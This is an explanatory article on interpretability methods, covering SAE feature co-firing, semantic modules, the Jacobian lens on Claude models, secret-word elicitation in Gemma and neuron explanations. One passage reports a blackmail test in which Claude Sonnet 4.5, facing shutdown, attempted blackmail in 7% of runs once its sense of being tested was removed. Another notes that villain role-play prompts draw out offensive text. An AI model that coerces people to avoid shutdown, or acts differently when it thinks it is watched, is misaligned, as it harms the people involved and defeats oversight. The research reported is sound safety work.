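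The score changes if the researcher ignores weak activations. Suppose that with a threshold of 1.5, the story feature is active in 200 documents and the insult feature in 120. The effect depends on whether the strong activations fall in the same documents:

| Threshold | Documents with both | Expected by chance | Normalised PMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0 | 150 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Above 1.5, mostly the same documents | 100 | 4.8 | 0.78 |
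| Above 1.5, mostly different documents | 40 | 4.8 | 0.44 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, the pair would pass in only one of the three cases. Weak activations are less likely to fit a feature's label, so a higher threshold usually gives cleaner counts, but it also leaves fewer documents to count.

Feature splitting has a similar effect. Suppose a larger SAE replaces the insult feature with one for insults in stories, active in 150 documents, and one for all other insults, active in 100. With the threshold back at zero, the first scores 0.72 with the story feature, and the second never co-fires with it. The strongest score rises from 0.57 to 0.72, although the documents are the same.

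### Filtering two billion pairs

An SAE of this size has about two billion pairs of features. Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as a feature for dogs and a feature for pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore look for pairs with a high normalised PMI whose labels have low similarity according to a text-embedding model. They also use a language model to discard features with labels about syntax. On real text, they can also remove pairs that mostly co-fire on the same token or on neighbouring tokens. Such pairs are often two features for one concept, at least one of them badly labelled.

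*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), an earlier forum post by the same team, also describes removing very common and very rare features. Very rare features can get inflated scores, just as rare words do.

The similarity filter relies on feature labels, which can be wrong. One feature labelled "black holes" is simply active on the word "black". If it co-fired with a feature for insults, the pair would pass the filter and look like a surprising link between astronomy and insults. The filter can also discard an informative link between two concepts whose labels are similar.

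The filter also leaves duplicates in the ranking. The SAE has 537 features labeled "Offensive request from the user". Pairs among them are easy to remove because their labels are identical, but if each one co-fired with the same ten story features, a single association would fill 5,370 places in the ranking. A person still has to read the passages behind the top pairs and decide which pairs describe the same association.

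### Offensive language and stories in Chatbot Arena

The forum post applies the method to 5,000 chatbot responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Several features for narrative fired together with features for offensive content, with normalised PMI above 0.8. The researchers suggest that much of the offensive text is written as stories because of the prompts people use to get it. For example, asking a chatbot to play a villain may work better than asking it for insults directly.

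To check the link without relying on the features, the researchers had a language model judge which responses were offensive and which were narrative. It classified 22% of the offensive responses as narrative and 14% of the narrative responses as offensive. The researchers describe the link as present but not extremely strong.

Even that depends on how common narrative responses are. If 5% of all responses were narrative, 22% would be over four times the chance rate and the normalised PMI would be 0.30, but if 22% were narrative, there would be no association. Whatever the overall share, these percentages cannot give a normalised PMI above 0.6 in a sample of 5,000, so the link between the concepts is clearly weaker than the link between the selected features.

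One reason is that "offensive" and "narrative" are broader than any single feature. Another is that the features labelled as offensive are often active on harmless text. A third is that selecting the top pairs from two billion will pick out many whose scores are high partly by luck.

### Comparison with other methods

The obvious alternative is to give the documents to a language model and ask what goes with what. This method did not find the link between stories and offensive content. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods more systematically by planting unusual combinations in 10,000 documents. They gave the language model ten batches of 1,000 documents and counted the batches in which it noticed each combination:

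| Planted combination | 0.2% of documents | 0.5% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian text with emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball rules with slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conservative economics in an academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Counting which features fire together turned up relevant pairs even when only 0.1% of the documents contained the planted combination. But the researchers identified those pairs by searching the feature labels for words such as "Croatian" and "emoji". Someone who didn't know what had been planted would have to notice the relevant pairs among the other candidates. The language model was also at a disadvantage because it read the documents in batches. When 0.2% of the documents were planted, each batch contained only about two of them, while the features were counted across all 10,000 documents.

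On real text, the researchers relabelled each feature in the selected pairs, had a language model judge where the labelled properties occurred, and recalculated the normalised PMI from these judgements. In samples of internet comments and the Pile, the pairs found by counting features generally scored higher than those suggested by a language model or by a topic model, which groups words that occur together. Random pairs of features mostly scored low.

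This shows that the original scores carry real information, but it is a less fair comparison of methods because Jiang and colleagues had selected the feature pairs for their high scores. A high-scoring association also isn't necessarily interesting. For example, one of the language model's suggestions for the Pile, that medical studies use specialised medical terminology, scored 0.94.

In the comments, features for offensive language co-fired with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, features for questions and answers co-fired with features for software because the dataset includes posts from the StackExchange websites. A reader could easily mistake this effect of the Pile's sources for a fact about how a model represents software.

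### From training data to a model's behaviour

Co-firing in text can still reveal something about a model if the text is its training data. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 examples used to train Tulu 3, a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. They made separate vectors for the prompts and the responses, and looked for prompt features that occurred together with response features. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred with features for hope in the responses, because many answers to mathematical problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

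The researchers then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu 3 had learned this habit. It had, and it used the phrase more often when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It even used the phrase in some coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chatbot version of the same base model, never used it. Only retraining Tulu 3 without those examples would prove that they caused the habit, but the phrase is so specific that another source seems unlikely.

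### When the SAE has divided one concept

The link between mathematics and hope exists in the text. Other high scores arise because the SAE has divided one concept among several features, or because the model uses the features together to produce an answer. Different evidence is needed for each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The texts combine two concepts | Independent judges find both concepts in the same documents, usually in different words |
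| The SAE has divided one concept | The features are active on the same tokens, and the link changes in an SAE of another size or sparsity |
| The model uses the features together | Removing or strengthening them changes the output in the predicted way |

More than one explanation can be true of the same pair. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in a project that began in the summer of 2024, looked for divided concepts by counting co-firing on single tokens. They used SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 49,152 features, and others for Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2, they ignored activations below 1.5. They scored each pair by its *Jaccard similarity*:

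Jaccard similarity = tokens on which both are active / tokens on which at least one is active

The same formula works for documents. In the example with 5,000 answers, the story and insult features score 150 / (400 + 250 − 150), or 0.30.

In GPT-2 Small, the average rate at which two features fired together fell as the SAE got larger. This is partly because a larger SAE has more possible pairs. If 30 features are active on every token, they form 435 pairs, out of about 295,000 possible pairs in an SAE with 768 features and 1.2 billion in one with 49,152. But pairs that fired together more often than chance predicts also became less common in larger SAEs. Clarke and colleagues conclude that strong co-firing occurs mainly in small SAEs with coarse features.

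The paper's most detailed example comes from Gemma 2 2B, where a group of features is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One feature is active in all of these phrases, another is strongest in "some of", and a third is strongest in "all of". The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature in "many of" and weaker in "almost all of". The relative strength of these two features therefore shows where a phrase falls on a scale from some to all, much as several features can each cover part of the circle of months.

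The score is high because both features are active on a single word, so it isn't evidence that writers often combine "some of" with "all of". In a sparser SAE for the same layer, with an average of 22 active features per token instead of about 80, a similar group of features separated the phrases into much more distinct categories. How much features fire together therefore depends partly on the SAE, even when the model is the same.

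Absorption lowers the score, because a general feature seldom fires together with a specific one that has replaced it. A low score therefore doesn't show that two concepts are unrelated.

### How to read a co-firing graph

Clarke and colleagues draw the results as a network. Each point is a feature, labelled with its number and the tokens it promotes. Darker points mark features that are active more often, and thicker lines mark higher Jaccard similarity. Nearly all the features are connected if every line is kept, so they remove lines below a similarity cut-off, which they raise until the largest connected group has at most 200 features. They leave out features with no remaining lines.

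The "of" group looks like a wheel, with the general feature as the hub and the more specific ones as spokes. This shape suggests that the spokes modify the hub's meaning. But Jaccard similarity is low whenever one feature is much more common than the other. If a hub is active on 1,000 tokens and a spoke is active on 100 of those tokens, the score is 0.1, even though the spoke is never active without the hub. A high cut-off can therefore remove the lines between a general concept and its specific cases.

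Lines between features can also have causes unrelated to meaning. In Gemma, many features fired together on the special token that marks the start of a text, which pushed the cut-off very high until the researchers excluded special tokens. A group of features with no obvious theme may still track something useful. One group in GPT-2 is active inside links to social media posts, and the combination of active features shows how many characters have passed since the last slash.

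### Removing and amplifying groups of features

Neither kind of count shows that the model uses the features. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing whole groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. They build each group, or *module*, from a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three worked examples:

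1. They run the prompt through the model, with an SAE of 16,384 features at each layer, and keep the five most active features on every token.
2. They link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
3. They remove features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, along with any feature that has no links.
4. They treat each connected group that remains as a module.
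5. They set each module's features to zero and measure how much the model's probabilities for the next token change. Usually only two or three modules have a large effect.

In this graph, lines join features in different layers, showing how a concept passes through the model. The lines alone are weak evidence, because two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1 whatever they represent.

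The prompts combined a *concept*, such as China, with a *relation*, such as "capital city". They covered three facts about ten countries, translations of 11 English words into three languages, and five operations, including past tense and antonym, on eight verbs. The model answered all the original prompts correctly.

The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. Without the China module, its top answers were other capitals, "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" (10%) and "Rome" (9.5%). Without the capital module, its top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", all at 12% or less, so the two modules evidently represent different parts of the question.

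Deng and colleagues then removed the module for something in the prompt and amplified another in its place. A test succeeded if the model gave the answer that fitted the new module:

| What they replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

When they asked for the language of China but replaced the China module with the one for Nigeria, the model answered "English" with a probability of 71%. The next most likely answers were "Yoruba" and the first letters of "Hausa", two other languages spoken in Nigeria. The module therefore does more than promote the word "Nigeria", which had a probability of only 4.4%.

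The method worked much worse for verbs. Attempts to switch the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never succeeded, so the results for countries may not apply to less factual associations.

The researchers also chose some modules partly by the effects of removing them. For countries, they picked the modules whose removal changed the answer in the most sensible way, and for the other tasks they merged several influential modules. This would make the removal results look better than those of an automatic method. The replacement tests are more convincing because they used differently worded prompts without worked examples.

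Searching by feature label would have missed these modules. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a feature whose label mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as about Scotland.

According to Deng and colleagues, modules capture concepts and relations more fully than single features do, and removing a module often leaves performance on other tasks intact. Modules should have some advantage, because each one changes several features in many layers, while a single feature is one direction in one layer.

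Removing a whole module also doesn't show how its features work together. Suppose removing either of two features alone lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.1. If removing both lowers it by 0.2, each feature contributes separately. If removing both lowers it by 2.0, each can largely make up for the loss of the other, and testing them one at a time would make both look unimportant.

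## Reading an activation as a list of words

Researchers who use sparse features must find the features and then interpret them, whereas a lens turns an activation directly into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation, but its lists are mostly meaningless in a model's earlier layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) proposed a correction, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

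### Why the logit lens misses concepts in earlier layers

In a model's earlier layers, a concept can have a different direction from the one it has at the end, so the unembedding matrix matches it with the wrong tokens. One test prompt required Sonnet 4.5 to get from Mars to the answer "red". The logit lens picked up both words in the later layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model.)

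The logit lens also treats every vector as a prediction of the next token, although a concept may matter only later. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him at the word "Jordan", such as that he played basketball. "Basketball" is likely to appear later in the text but hardly ever comes straight after "Jordan", so a method based only on next-token predictions may rank it low.

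### From a small change to a ranked list

The J-lens measures what an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For a given layer, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a position.
2. Change one number in the residual stream there by a tiny amount, and record how the final layer's vectors change at that position and every later one.
3. Do this for every number in the stream. The ratios of final change to initial change form a table called a *Jacobian matrix*.
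4. Average these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
5. Multiply an activation by the average matrix, then apply the unembedding matrix as usual.

In practice, a program gets the ratios from backpropagation, the method that also calculates weight changes in training, so nobody has to alter the numbers one by one. The formulas are:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

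lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The second formula becomes the logit lens if J_ℓ is replaced with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured changes at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

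In this invented example, the residual stream has two numbers. At the final layer, the first number is the logit for "spider" and the second is the logit for "eight". At a middle layer, the model represents a spider as (0, 1), which the logit lens would translate as "eight". To see what the second number does at this layer, a researcher raises it by 0.1 in three prompts:

| Prompt | Change in "spider" logit | Change in "eight" logit |
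| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about how many legs a spider has | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| A story about a spider | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| A description of a cobweb | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Dividing the averages by 0.1 gives 0.6 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the J-lens ranks "spider" first. With the first prompt alone, "eight" would come first, because the model uses the concept of a spider in that prompt to work out a number. Averaging reduces the influence of any one prompt and keeps the words that the concept makes more likely across many contexts.

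A J-lens list therefore describes the link between a representation and the model's possible outputs. Because this link is an average over ordinary text, most of it unrelated to spiders, the list can be wrong about a particular prompt. The list also isn't a forecast of the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens predicted Sonnet 4.5's next token less accurately than the logit lens through most of the model.

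### Comparison with two other lenses

The *tuned lens* also corrects for differences between layers, but it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to return the answer without the intermediate steps. On the Mars prompt, it returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because it adds a fixed vector regardless of the text. Its word lists at those layers therefore give no information about the passage.

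Nanda attributes the difference to what each method estimates. The tuned lens in effect learns what the final layer usually contains when an activation is about basketball, including related ideas that later layers compute. The J-lens estimates the effect of making the activation very slightly more about basketball. This change is too small to set off further processing, so the result stays closer to what the activation already contains.

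To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known concept that appeared neither in the text nor as the next word. On all six sets, the J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four. It still did better than both when averaged over ten prompts instead of a thousand. Nanda points out that a version limited to effects on the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from including later positions.

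*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, shows a similar difference in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This result comes from only one prompt, chosen because the intermediate step is obvious.

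### Counting to five

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." While the model counted to five, the J-lens ranked "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" near the top, and "halfway" and "done" tracked the progress of the count. In the last few layers, the lists switched to the token the model was about to write.

The words about introspection are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompt mentions introspection. In a separate test, a prompt named a concept and the model then copied an unrelated sentence. Naming the concept was enough to bring it to the top of a list on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added little. "Halfway" and "done" are more informative. They appear in neither the prompt nor the output, so the model must have computed how far through the task it was.

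The researchers read these results in an interactive viewer. Its main table has a column for each token position and a row for each layer, and each cell shows the top-ranked word. Selecting a position shows the full list at every layer, and selecting a layer shows the lists at every position. The user can also pin a word, such as "halfway". A heat map then shows that word's rank in every cell, and a line chart traces its rank. Neuronpedia hosts J-lens lists for open models.

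Readers can easily find a suggestive word in such a table, because a text of 40 tokens viewed at 25 layers has 1,000 cells, and the top ten words in each make 10,000 entries. The heat map helps because a word that ranks highly across many neighbouring cells is less likely to be there by chance. But users choose which words to pin, and they usually pin the ones that fit their idea of what the model is doing.

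Arithmetic is a stricter test because the intermediate steps are known in advance. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The J-lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the last layers. Interventions at different depths confirmed that the model used the numbers in that order.

### What appears after the word "shark"

The most direct test of association used comma-separated lists of words. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark", the J-lens list contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". It mixed words for similar animals and for things related to sharks, much as a list of human associations would.

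After the model had read eight animal names, the J-lens lists consisted mostly of animal words, many of which had not appeared in the text. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with longer lists, of 80 words, and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer from 38 to 92. When the 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them, including those still unread, were present after the model had read the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer.

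When a J-lens list contains twenty animals, the model is more likely representing the category "animal" than keeping track of twenty animals. The lens can show a category only through words that belong to it. When colours followed the animals, a single colour word was enough to replace most of the animals in the list.

### Swapping one concept for another

At each layer ℓ, each token has its own direction, given by the token's row in W_U multiplied by J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues call this direction the token's J-lens vector. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each vector an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). The swap produces (1, 5, 7). Real J-lens vectors are not at right angles to each other, so the calculation must also account for their overlap.

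Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" were swapped, it answered "6". J-lens vectors are by design the directions that make the model say particular words, but here the swap changed an answer that was neither "spider" nor "ant". The model could reach "6" only by using the fact that ants have six legs.

Across 50 questions of this kind, with replacement concepts chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

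Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and derives the number from it. If swapping the animals changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" partly overlaps with the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. The result may not hold everywhere. When Nanda repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept on some of the prompts he tried.

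Another test swapped "France" for "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. A larger version covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%), including 42 of the 48 about countries but none of the 48 about numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101.

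Failures were most common when the original concept's J-lens vector was weakly present in the activation. The model may handle small numbers differently, or it may use directions for them that the J-lens does not find. The evidence for a reusable representation is therefore strong for countries and weak for numbers.

### A small part of the activation with most of the effect

Swapping J-lens vectors shows that these directions matter, but other directions for the same concept might matter just as much. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the J-lens by averaging the model's activations on prompts about a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into its closest approximation by a sum of at most 25 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. They call the set of all such sums the *J-space*.

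They tried both parts in two experiments. In one, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions like the one about spiders.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest words | New answer ranked first in two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
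| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed in later processing | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounts for only about 6–7% of the variation in the concept vectors in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second. The researchers scaled all interventions in the first experiment to the same size, so the weak effect of the other part is not due to a smaller intervention.

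The two-step questions are more convincing than the first experiment, because the answer is not the word that the researchers swapped in.

### Words the model doesn't use, and information without words

A word can appear in the list without affecting the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. The language's name appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often whether the model had to continue the passage, notice a change of language, name the language or answer a question about it.

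They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model called the passage French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that required naming or reasoning about the language, and almost never affected the other two tasks. "Spanish" was in the list in all four tasks, and only the intervention showed which tasks depended on it.

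Conversely, a model can use information that doesn't appear in the list of words. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, Sonnet 4.5 has to keep track of how many characters are in each line. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the text and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model must therefore have used some other representation of the line's length to decide where to break them.

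The readout also depends on the question before the text. In one example, the model read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When asked to supply that word, the model gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not in the lists. It did appear, at three positions in the same passage, when the model was asked to name the next word's part of speech.

### Removing the top words

To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words so that the removal would not simply stop it from giving its answer.

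The widest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It had almost no effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged the sentiment of a text, or found an answer in a passage. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on math problems fell less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, probably because it could read its intermediate results from what it had written.

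Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. But the full paper includes TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, among the tasks on which Sonnet 4.5 fell well below Haiku 4.5. The difference between tasks that depend on the J-space and tasks that don't is evidently more complicated than reasoning versus recalling facts. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given task will depend on the J-space.

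In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the model worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the J-lens lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and other words that suggest an artificial situation.

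Before the removal, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 71% of its answers and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Afterwards, it called the scenario a test in 3% of its answers and attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). Its belief that the situation was artificial therefore seems to have contributed to its good behaviour. Other factors also contributed, since the model still refused in most runs and often gave an ethical reason. The researchers had picked the words from lists for the same six prompts they used in the experiment, so the result may not carry over to other scenarios.

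### Concepts the J-lens can't show

The lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names. It showed "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A reader who didn't know the context might think "black" meant the colour.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a partial remedy, the *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that end just before the word would appear. The word's vector is the average activation at the end of these passages, after a statistical adjustment for what all such passages share. This lens returned "blackmail" as a whole word. Swapping its vectors for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the vectors for the first tokens of the two names didn't. But the template lens sometimes skips to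 the answer, as the tuned lens does, and some words rank highly in unrelated texts. Someone also has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

J-lens lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they do and the average matrix fails to translate it. One experiment suggests that the activations themselves change at that point. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it was nearly always close to one of the two. They measured this without the J-lens, so the boundary is not just a product of the method. Earlier layers could still contain concepts that the lens misses.

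Most of what the model represents is outside the J-space, even in the middle layers. At any position in those layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. In a comparison with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of the SAE's features had a direction close to a small set of J-lens vectors. The others included features for the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings. The top J-lens words for these features were unrelated to the text that activated them, so their top-activating text is a better guide to their meaning.

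A list also leaves out how its words relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a statement that spiders have eight legs or from a question about which animals do. Some lists make no sense to a reader, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

Nanda reports that his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B confirmed the paper's core claims, and he finds the case for a shared set of intermediate concepts persuasive. He is less sure of the detailed claims about the set's structure, which may not hold for other models. He expects the J-lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, and sees it mainly as a source of hypotheses. He also expects errors to matter more in interventions, because removing a vector that only partly matches a concept leaves some of the concept behind and disturbs something else.

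His group has also found preliminary signs that the lists can include words that comment on the text. For ambiguous sentences, the lists from Qwen included Chinese characters for "what does this mean", and these seemed to affect how the model processed the sentence.

### A secret word as a test with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of what Claude represents at a given moment, so it is hard to tell how much a lens misses. One workaround is to train a model to hide something specific, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They used the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it.

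Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B were trained, each with its own secret word, such as "smile" or "dance". The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so each model had to infer it from the hints. Every secret word was a common noun and a single token.

They then tried to recover the words in several ways. The logit lens method averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the model's whole response, leaving out tokens the model had written. The SAE method picked the features with the highest average activation at the same layer and used a prepared table to translate them into words. Methods without access to the model's internals included asking the model for the word, using trick prompts, starting its answer with a phrase such as "My secret word is", and having a second model, Gemma 3 12B, guess the word from the hints.

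| Method | Secret found in at least one of 10 attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Trick prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the answer, before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the answer, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Second model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
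| SAE, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| SAE, top five features | 55% | 35% |

Both internal methods found secrets that the models never revealed when asked. But the secret was the top word in only about one response in six with the logit lens, and one in eight with the SAE, so someone who didn't know it would have had to pick it out from other candidates. The top-five measure is also more lenient than it looks, because five words from each of ten responses can add up to 50 different guesses, while the second model made at most ten.

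The best method overall was to guess the secret word from the hints. Cywiński and colleagues reasonably argue that this wouldn't help with a model that was hiding an objective and giving no hints about it. But the hints also limit what the test shows about the lens. A model describing a smile may represent "smile" just because the description is about smiling. Running the original Gemma 2 over the same hints would help show how much of the signal comes from the secret itself rather than from the hints.

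The test also favours the logit lens. All the secrets are single tokens, and the researchers chose layer 32 because the secret word often showed up there. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the SAE might do relatively better with a secret that no single token can express.

### Sentences instead of word lists

Some newer methods translate an activation into sentences, which can express concepts with longer names and the relations between concepts. One of these is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is text. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of the activation. A second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when this vector is close to the original activation.

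According to Gurnee and colleagues, such methods require far more resources than the J-lens and carry a greater risk of *confabulation*, meaning details that have no basis in the activation. With natural language autoencoders, part of the risk comes from training the two models together. Suppose the verbaliser tends to write "a nurse in Boston" whenever a text is formal and about illness, whether or not it mentions Boston. The reconstructor can learn that "Boston" signals formal medical prose and use it to rebuild the activation more accurately, which raises the reward even when the detail is false. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that every statement in the description is true.

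Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative called the *oracle lens*, which makes such private codes less likely. It also writes phrases, but they first trained its reconstructor to give each phrase a vector like those of the template lens, then kept the reconstructor fixed while they trained the model that writes the phrases. In the blackmail scenario, where the J-lens could show only "black", the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him".

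They suspect that it confabulates less than a natural language autoencoder, but it reconstructs much less of the activation. In Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation on average, after an adjustment that gives all directions similar weight. A natural language autoencoder is meant to describe the whole activation, including the large part that may have no natural description in words.

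## Reading single neurons in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders both use a second trained network to interpret the model. Researchers might not need one if they could understand the model's own neurons. Many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped convince them that neurons were polysemantic, argued that most neurons have one main meaning.

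### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

One of the most discouraging results about neurons came from a project that Cammarata himself had started at OpenAI. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation.
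2. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some test passages.
3. A program compared the predictions with the real activations. The score was essentially a correlation, so 1 meant perfect predictions and 0 meant useless ones.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most lenient criterion. Their explanations scored above 0.7, which means predictions based on them accounted for about half of the variation in activation.

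A neuron with a single meaning can easily miss that mark. Suppose a neuron responds to words that begin with "pr", including words written in base64 code. GPT-4 explains it as "words beginning with 'pr'", which is correct, and then makes one of two sets of predictions:

| Token | Real activation | Prediction if GPT-4 misses the encoded word | Prediction if GPT-4 recognises it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
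| print | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| price | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| pride | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| an encoded "pr" word | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| six unrelated tokens | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

The correlation is 0.48 for the first set and 0.74 for the second, so only the second would pass. The 1.7% therefore reflects how well GPT-4 writes and uses explanations, as well as how many meanings the neurons have.

### 70% of neurons and 90% of poles

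Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have just one main meaning. The margin of sampling error is only about four percentage points. The judging is a larger source of uncertainty, because the result depends on what Cammarata accepts as one meaning.

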